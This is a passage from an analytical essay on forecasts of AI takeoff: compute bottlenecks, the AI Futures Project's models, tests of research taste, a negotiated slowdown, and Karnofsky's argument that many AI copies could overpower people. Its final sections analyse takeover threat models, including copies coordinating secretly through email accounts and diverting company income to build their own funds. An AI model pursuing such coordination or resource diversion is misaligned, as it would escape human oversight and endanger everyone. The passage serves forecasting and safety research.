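Training time could also slow progress. The ninth doubling in the example takes about two weeks, but the largest training runs can last three months or more. To keep up that pace, AI would have to find improvements that need no new training run, such as further training of an existing model, or learn to train new models much faster. Chan and colleagues do not know how far either approach can go.

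### The compute objection

The main objection to these models is that AI research needs computers as well as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute used to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the next model. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same machines, but if they all have to wait for compute to test their ideas, most of the extra labour achieves little.

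Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the AI trends group Epoch AI, made this argument in April 2025 in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and only a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He thought that even with many orders of magnitude more research effort, progress would soon be limited by experimental compute and data. He added that most important software innovations take a lot of compute to discover and work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, gives large gains with a lot of training compute but small ones with little.

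Erdil also doubted that a researcher's job is much easier to automate than other remote work, because real jobs involve messy details that tests of coding or reasoning leave out. He based his 20-year estimate partly on revenue. He estimated that AI would earn about $20 trillion a year if it did all remote work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate, but growth this fast usually slows. He also made an estimate based on hardware. In 20 years, $10 trillion a year of spending might buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, and he thought this was a reasonable point for AI's work to become more economically important than people's.

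Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. Davidson and Houlden gave 60%, but they assume that AI has already automated AI research, and Erdil doesn't. If AI research is about as likely to be automated within the decade as remote work, to which Erdil gave a 30% chance, his 10% implies about a one-in-three chance once automation has happened. So a good part of the disagreement is about when automation will arrive. Erdil also called his arguments against a software explosion "not very strong".

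He did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate much until AI had automated a large part of the economy. There is now some evidence against this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

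Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half. This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which a company would have more AI labour but could not add chips at the same rate.

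### Can labour replace compute?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and AI increases labour 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. Useful research effort then rises about 266-fold if σ is 2 and about 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, however much labour AI adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A stronger shift towards compute in response would imply a higher σ, meaning that compute can more easily substitute for labour.

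In the first version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, the inputs are labour and total research compute. This gives σ = 2.58, so the two are good substitutes and an explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. The second version replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages because the models kept growing. This version gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

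Neither result is firm. The analysis has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. In the first version, calculating the price of compute another way lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value at which labour and compute stop being good substitutes.

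The truth may lie in between, and even σ = 1 would considerably raise the r needed. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of research effort. If past estimates of r reflect growth in both inputs, r would have to be above about 1.8 for AI labour to accelerate progress by itself. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and only the highest would exceed that threshold.

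### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could slow research but that AI may find ways around it, as he and Eth concluded in 2025. Chan and colleagues list several possible ways. AI could learn to predict from small experiments what will work in large models. Better software could reduce the compute each experiment needs. Researchers could also switch to methods that need less compute, or find improvements by reasoning without running experiments.

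Whitfill and Wu's second version shows what the first two would have to achieve. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the usual size, they can run a thousand times as many. But that gain happens only once, and it does not remove the bottleneck unless researchers' predictions keep improving as models grow. Software improvements that reduce the compute an experiment needs may not help either, because they also make the largest models more powerful. An experiment that has to keep up with those models uses as much of the company's compute as before.

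Whether experiments have to keep up is unknown. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. They call the evidence on compute mixed, although Davidson and Ho, Whitfill's co-author, are both listed as authors or advisers on the paper. A shortage of compute would also matter less if AI had better research taste and wasted fewer experiments.

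Even a severe compute bottleneck would probably not stretch the lag to many decades, because AI companies would keep buying chips after automating their research. If this kept progress at about today's pace, a gap of three to ten years' worth of progress would take three to ten years to close. Someone who expected full automation in 2030 and accepted the compute objection might therefore date takeover capability to between 2033 and 2040, instead of 2031. The lag would be longer if growth in computing also slowed.

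### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which bears on both sides of this argument. Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Yet Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

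Kaplan's statement shows that software has improved quickly, but it doesn't determine r, which also depends on how much research the improvement took. At one doubling every 4.5 months, software doubles about 2.7 times a year. If cumulative research doubled once in that year, r would be 2.7, but if it doubled three times, r would be 0.9 and progress under full automation would slow down.

The figure of 10^26 operations helps Davidson's case a little. If the best models take less compute to train than outsiders thought, a company can run more experiments at close to their size. But the figure covers only the training of the released models, and a company may use far more compute on the experiments that lead up to them. Kaplan's remark about the importance of compute suggests that compute for these experiments is still a serious constraint.

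Some of his other data suggest that existing estimates of r miss part of the progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because of improvements in a later stage, reinforcement learning. An estimate of r based only on pretraining would show almost no progress across the three models. However, reinforcement learning also uses compute, so it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to better algorithms.

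Chan and colleagues say a better estimate of r would need data on how AI companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Most of this information is available only to the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it.

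## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts each step from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence (ASI). Its forecasts start earlier than Davidson and Houlden's model, which begins once AI has fully automated AI research. The group published its first takeoff forecast with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, replaced it with a more detailed model in December 2025, and revised that model in August 2026.

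### The April 2025 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder the AI Futures Project uses now. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 copies of this AI for every human researcher, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research; a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better than the best human researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median; and finally ASI.

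For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the company's human researchers would need if they could study the AI they had but not use it for research, and if they got no more computing power. They then divided that time by the speedup they expected from AI. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a step that would take people three years, which a fivefold speedup would cut to three-fifths of a year.

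The speedup also rises during each step, because the AI keeps improving. The table is based on their central estimates and assumes that the speedup grows by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human progress.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Speedup from AI, start to end | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5x to 25x | 4.8 months |
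| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 1.9 months |

Without AI, people would need 118 years to complete the three steps, while AI would finish them in about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave a median of 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. The medians for the individual steps do not add up to the median for the total because the forecast ranges have long tails.

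Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the most reasoning for the first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. They put the chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher at 15%. Otherwise, people might have to build new training environments that teach research skills, which would take them about two years, or five if the training needed much more computing power. AI might also lack something more basic, such as the ability to learn from little data, which they guessed would take people about five years to fix. The fivefold speedup allows for bottlenecks, since coding would become perhaps 100 times as fast but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for this step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

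The later steps are closer to guesswork. For the last step, the 80% interval for the time humans alone would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to even ask about these human-only times. The 80% interval for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so the one-year lag that readers took from *AI 2027* is the middle of a very wide range. Some of the very late dates also come from assuming that computing power stays fixed, when a real company would keep buying chips.

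### Dating the Automated Coder

The December 2025 model drops that restriction and simulates the growth of a company's computing power, staff and software together. The AI Futures Project divides the model into three stages. AI automates coding in the first, comes to match the best human researchers' taste in the second, and improves itself without human help in the third.

Changing the model moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder more than any new data had. With Lifland's central estimates, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The largest part of the difference, about two years, arose because early automation has a smaller effect in the new model. The old model left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth rate of software forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up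 research before the superhuman coder arrived.

The group initially forecast the Automated Coder's arrival by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Each forecaster had to guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's guess was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that replacing Kokotajlo's figure with his own delays the forecast arrival by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029.

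The Automated Coder's date depends even more on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it is, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. But in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing only the parameter for this effect can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely.

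Kwa built a model that doesn't use time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. The share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. People do the rest, which limits the overall speed of research. If AI does 99% of the tasks, human labour becomes 100 times as productive. Even with these cautious assumptions, Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He expects any reasonable model to yield a date before 2036 for superhuman AI researchers, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

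Kwa's result supports the AI Futures Project's dates for automation, but not a short lag afterwards. In his model, multiplying labour productivity by 100 raises research output by a factor of only about 1.6 to 5, and growth in computing power contributes more. He also leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, so he says his model addresses the time until automation, not takeoff.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project also considered its reliance on time horizons a serious weakness, so it added a method based on coding uplift, which is its favourite, and another based on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points that AI has gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company with an Automated Coder to earn.

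All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that they were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the pace were 60%.

However, these methods are less independent than they look. The same few people guessed the inputs to all of them, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift figures. The group acknowledges that it may have leaned subconsciously towards its existing views.

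A reader of the August post raised another problem. However much AI speeds up engineers, a company can't dismiss them if they still do one thing AI can't. In the AI Futures Project's model, this last human task disappears at some finite level of capability, because the group thinks AI will eventually be able to do all coding, but in Kwa's model it never does. The trend in uplift doesn't show which model is right, because it would look much the same under both until AI had automated nearly everything.

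### Research taste and the ratio b

In the second and third stages, most of the speed comes from research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the model, taste multiplies the value of experiments, so a company with twice the taste gets twice the research from the same computing power. In December, Lifland's central estimate was that the best researcher at a leading company had 3.7 times the taste of the median one.

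Lifland said on AXRP that he expects research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, to matter more than coding. According to the model, unlimited coding labour would speed up research perhaps 15-fold. The company could then write any program instantly, but it would still have limited computing power for experiments and would be no better at choosing them. Better taste partly overcomes the compute limit by making each experiment more valuable.

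Whether better taste can make progress accelerate depends on how quickly AI gains taste as its software improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The AI Futures Project combines these in a ratio called b. Suppose AI has fully automated AI research and only its taste improves, while its computing power and coding ability stay fixed. Then b is how long each doubling of research speed takes, divided by how long the previous doubling took. Progress accelerates if b is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1.

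Lifland's median estimates in December gave a b of about 1.2. Under those estimates, software must become about 16 times as efficient for AI's taste to double, which takes about 2.4 times as much research as the previous doubling. Since researchers are twice as productive after each doubling, the next one takes 20% longer. If the first took six months, the fourth would take a little over ten months.

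In the median case, taste alone does not produce an accelerating explosion. But the inputs are very uncertain, and b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations. In 17% it was below 0.7, roughly its value in the April 2025 forecast, which used a much higher r than Davidson's central estimate of 1.2. Progress continues even when b is above 1, because companies will keep adding chips and better coding will still help a little. Many simulations with b above 1 therefore reach ASI within a few years.

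Most of the change from the earlier forecast came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. The group based this estimate on how fast AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields. Nobody knows whether research taste will follow the same pattern, and small changes to the estimate matter. In August, Lifland raised his figure for the speed of improvement by about a tenth, and his ratio between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4. If everything else stays at his December values, b falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo thinks AI gains taste faster still. Putting his August estimates into the same formula gives about 0.9, which is slightly past the threshold for acceleration, while Lifland's figure is slightly short of it.

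### Tests of research taste

Lifland made these changes after seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was about level with human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. Jaffe and Sherburn published more detailed evidence in *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that separates research taste from coding ability. The human or AI being tested describes experiments in general terms but never writes code. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results for every participant, so skilled programmers gain no advantage. It is not told whether the participant is a human or an AI.

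Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts on each of eight tasks. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, this efficiency had doubled about every three months.

This is close to what the AI Futures Project means by taste, and the growth is much faster than Lifland's December estimates suggest. On those estimates, AI's taste doubles when effective compute grows about 16-fold, which takes about 13 months at the 13-fold annual growth that Greenblatt estimated in 2025. A doubling every three months, taken at face value, would put b well below 1, even allowing for faster AI progress in 2026. And if AI already has the taste of a top researcher when the Automated Coder arrives, the second stage could be very short.

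But eight small tasks can't support such a strong conclusion. Each task had to be one that experts could do well with at most 40 hours on a single graphics processor. The experiments that matter most to an AI company may use thousands of processors for weeks, so the company gets few tries at them. Each task also came with a goal and an automatic score, so the researchers didn't have to decide which problem was worth working on.

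AI does worse on tests of that kind of judgement. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the work researchers published in those fields in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on the concrete approaches. In another test, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with their choices about 77% of the time and the best AI model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

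Both tests score an AI by how closely it agrees with people. An AI with better taste than the researchers would also disagree with them, so a low score can't distinguish poor taste from unusual taste. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by scoring results. It is better evidence that AI can choose experiments well once somebody has set a goal, while the other two tests give some reason to doubt that AI can yet set the goals. The AI Futures Project's definition of taste includes both skills, and an AI company would still need people to set the goals.

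### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

With Lifland's estimates, the December model gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts were 30% and 60%. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it left out the effect of AI on hardware. AI might design better chips, help to manufacture them and automate much of the wider economy. These things take longer than software improvements, but he thought they might make a substantial difference even within a year. AI companies with vast amounts of labour could also move to kinds of research that need less computing power.

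The adjustment for hardware matters most in simulations where software progress doesn't accelerate, which is why Lifland raised the three-year figure by 17 percentage points and the one-year figure by only four. He thought correcting unknown mistakes in the model would more likely lead to a forecast of slower takeoff than faster, but that the reasons to expect a faster one were stronger. The size of the adjustment is a judgement, and new chip factories take years to build, so the 60% is less secure than the 30%. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and trusted the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of the Automated Coder. He did not expect much evidence on takeoff during 2026, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact inputs.

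The August 2026 update made the model's takeoff somewhat slower. In the earlier version, a company benefited from a better algorithm as soon as its researchers found it, but in reality it often has to train a new AI model first. The group now simulates the leading company's training runs, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues had raised this issue earlier.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, made his own adjustments to the time from the Automated Coder to top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), an earlier endpoint than ASI. To allow for automated chip production, he gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal chances. This halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than ten years by three-quarters. Because he worried that simple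 models leave out steps that must happen one after another, he also gave each takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, which cuts the probability of a shorter takeoff by a quarter.

These limits are round numbers chosen by intuition, but they show that Halstead puts less probability than the model on a takeoff lasting a few weeks and much less on one lasting a decade. He therefore puts more on a takeoff lasting between six months and five years.

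### The dates these forecasts imply

The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier than the dates it published in April. The table gives the forecasters' most recent medians, either stated or implied by their statements. The lag figures date from the beginning of 2026.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | around mid-2028 | around mid-2030 |
| TED-AI | early 2029 or before | around mid-2033 |
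| Lag from Automated Coder to ASI | 1.5 years | 2 years |

Lifland's date for TED-AI is based on his January 2026 median of January 2035, which the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved a year and a half earlier. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He thought the model's figures for the same dates, 70% and nearly 90%, were too confident.

Adding Kokotajlo's lag to his date for the Automated Coder gives ASI around the end of 2029. The same sum for Lifland gives mid-2032, which is too early to be his median for ASI, because he doesn't expect even the weaker TED-AI until about mid-2033. His distributions, like Greenblatt's, have long tails of late dates (in December his 90th percentile for the Automated Coder was 2085), so adding medians gives too early a date.

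If AI needs to be superintelligent to take over, Kokotajlo's forecasts put takeover capability at around 2030, and Lifland's put it some time after mid-2033. If TED-AI is enough, the dates are about 2029 and 2033. These dates don't include the time AI might need to acquire robots, factories or weapons.

The dates also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group settled on this assumption only in August. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for government action, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is likely would give later dates.

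### How a deliberate slowdown could change the lag

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to restrain AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

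Under the deal, companies stop improving the software of their most advanced AI in about 2030, when a software intelligence explosion is close. They keep adding computing power, so AI still improves, but more slowly. The plan includes a pause at TED-AI in the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

The deal will hold only if each country can check that the other is not training forbidden models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes monitoring equipment for data centres, which would take one or two years to develop, and auditors in chip factories who track where new chips go. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites open to American inspection, and China could be equally confident about American chips.

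A successful deal would stretch the time from automated AI research to superintelligence from a year or two to about ten, but it might delay takeover capability by less. By the mid-2030s the world would have large numbers of AI systems as good as the best human experts, and hundreds of times as much computing power as in 2030. If that is enough to overpower humanity, takeover capability would arrive around five years before superintelligence. The extra years would mainly give people time to make sure that such systems did not aim to take over.

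Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like it will happen, so this possibility has a limited effect on a forecast. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of ASI by 2033 without a slowdown, and a deal would certainly delay ASI past that date, the overall chance falls to between 48% and 57%. Milder slowdowns may be more likely, but they would delay ASI less.

If a deal collapsed, the lag could be much shorter than if there had never been a deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the computing power that builds up under the plan to fuel stacked inside a city with a fire outside. The world's stock of computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have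 taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

Companies would also have discovered algorithms that the deal did not allow them to use. Whoever broke the deal could adopt these at once. If a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion in 2030, the chips added during the pause might make one possible.

The 14-hour figure is hard to believe. It comes from applying a rough rule across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, and some delays won't shrink at the same rate. A company must still train models, test them and wait for one result before it can plan the next experiment. Halstead accounts for this with a six-month minimum. But a lag longer than 14 hours could still be dangerous. Even at a tenth of the estimated speed, an explosion that began in 2040 would take about six days.

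Plan A would let each side destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other country. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return, along with many of the factories and robots its economy had come to depend on. Even if the government did act, a few days of hesitation could be too long.

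Forethought therefore leans towards starting with the opposite policy, in which countries stop building chips and improve AI slowly through software. A collapse would then leave less hardware for a sudden explosion. But software advances are easier to steal or use in secret, and smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways that people can't read. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer, but points out that a country can add chips later much more easily than it can persuade its companies to destroy them.

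## Holden Karnofsky's argument from the number of copies

Greenblatt, Davidson and the AI Futures Project mostly estimate how long AI would take to become much better than people at research. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued that AI might not have to be better than people to overpower them. He considered AI that could do roughly the same intellectual work as a remote worker. He thought the company that built the first such system could immediately run hundreds of millions of copies of it, and that these copies could come to outnumber people, gather more resources than them and defeat them. If he is right, the lag between AGI and takeover capability could be close to zero.

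Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside whether AI would want to do this and asked readers to suppose that people kept building AI systems that cooperated to overthrow them. He thought a superintelligence could also win by the means Bostrom had described, such as hacking, manipulation and new weapons, but that the danger did not depend on superintelligence. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he again argued that AI no smarter than people might take over.

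### The arithmetic

Training an AI model takes far more computing than running it, so the hardware that trained one model can run many copies. Karnofsky based his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would use 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

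10^16 seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 320 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky noted that this was over 1,000 times Google's staff, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

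The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If the company did all 10^30 operations in three months, its hardware could run four times as many copies, or about 1.3 billion.

Karnofsky chose his inputs to represent AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He assumed that running the AI would take about a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it would take about ten times the computing Cotra expected to be available for a training run by that year.

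### The same calculation for 2026

The 10^26 operations that Kaplan gave as a ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models are a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy takes the same compute to run, that is enough for about 32,000 copies for a year instead of 320 million. *backslashN's Shortform* (BackslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year.

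None of these models can do everything a remote worker can. The calculation shows how many copies a company could run if a training run of that size were enough to produce AGI. 32,000 copies would equal the workforce of a large company, far short of what it would take to rival humanity.

The amount of computation needed to run each copy is the least certain input. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce each token, or piece of a word. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. To keep pace with that person, it would have to produce about 28 to 280 tokens per second, which takes between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second. Karnofsky's figure is near the high end of this range. At the low end, 10^26 operations would run about 1.1 million copies for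 a year. But GPT-5 could do only some of a person's work, and AI that could do all of it might need much more computation.

### Counting chips instead of training runs

A count of copies based on one training run is too low if the company owns much more hardware than the run needed. Epoch AI estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips just for running models, enough for around 10^25 operations a day. In ten days, those chips could do as many operations as a 10^26 training run.

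Epoch AI also estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If they ran as efficiently as OpenAI's, each would do about 2.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The table gives the number of copies that could run non-stop for a year at three amounts of compute per copy.

| Computing available | 10^13 operations per second per copy | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 10^15 (near Cotra's central estimate) |
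|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run (10^30 operations) | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |
| Grok 4's training run (5 × 10^26) | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| A 2026 Claude training run (10^26) | 320,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | 12 million | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| All AI chips, end of 2025 | 390 million | 39 million | 3.9 million |

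The last row assumes that every AI chip in the world runs copies of the same system and does nothing else.

Epoch AI also measured OpenAI's capacity in tokens, and got a very different answer for the same hardware. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. Using the token counts from METR's tasks instead gave 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate includes only work that GPT-5 could already do.

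Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once at the end of 2027, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many AI chips companies could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Because agents don't stop for nights or weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

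These worldwide totals assume that all the chips are installed and running agents. If companies ran agents on only a fifth of them, the range for the best models would fall from roughly 33–167 million agents to 7–33 million. An agent's working hours are also worth less than a person's if it often fails at the job.

The amount of text an agent has to keep in context may matter even more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per session, that is enough for about 570 million sessions with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer one. An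 AI doing a person's job for months might need to keep far more than 128,000 tokens in context, unless developers found a more efficient way to store what it learned.

Karnofsky's method leaves this out because it counts only operations. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) also accounts for a chip's memory and its communication with other chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Counting only operations can therefore overestimate the number of copies when agents have a lot to remember, and can also miss much of the improvement in newer chips.

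### Would the copies be able to act together?

Karnofsky mostly assumes that the copies would coordinate. In a footnote, he says they would have many ways to do so, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. This explains how they could communicate but not how they could agree on a plan without anyone noticing.

An estimate of takeover capability can fairly assume that the copies are willing to take over, but not that millions of them can organise in secret, because doing so is part of the capability. Copies of one model have an advantage over human conspirators because they are nearly identical, so each can predict fairly well what the others would do in its place. Their similarity also helps developers, because a test that catches one copy planning a revolt gives strong evidence about all the rest.

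Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a civil war or revolution. Rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then join in quickly once they see a real chance of winning, so he expects some warning signs but doubts people would react in time. The comparison also suggests that the copies could fail as many revolts do, because some move too early and others wait to see who wins.

### Speed

AI can write faster than a person can think, but this doesn't always make it faster at a job. At 35 tokens a second, a session produces text at about four times Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to one million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, and at that speed it would take between 48 minutes and eight hours to produce them.

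A chip that serves fewer sessions can run each of them faster, so companies can also use the same hardware to run either a very large population of copies at ordinary speed or a smaller population at higher speed. A takeover plan that needed both the large population and the higher speed would require more hardware.

### Money, equipment and human help

Karnofsky expects the copies to have skills like those of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, and thinks they might build a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. Li and Bye's forecast gives some support for the idea that the sums would be large. If a fifth of the computing power they forecast served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough, and hundreds of millions of new workers would probably drive down the price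 of their labour. The money would also go to the companies that own the AI, so to build up its own funds, the AI would have to divert some of that income or earn more in secret.

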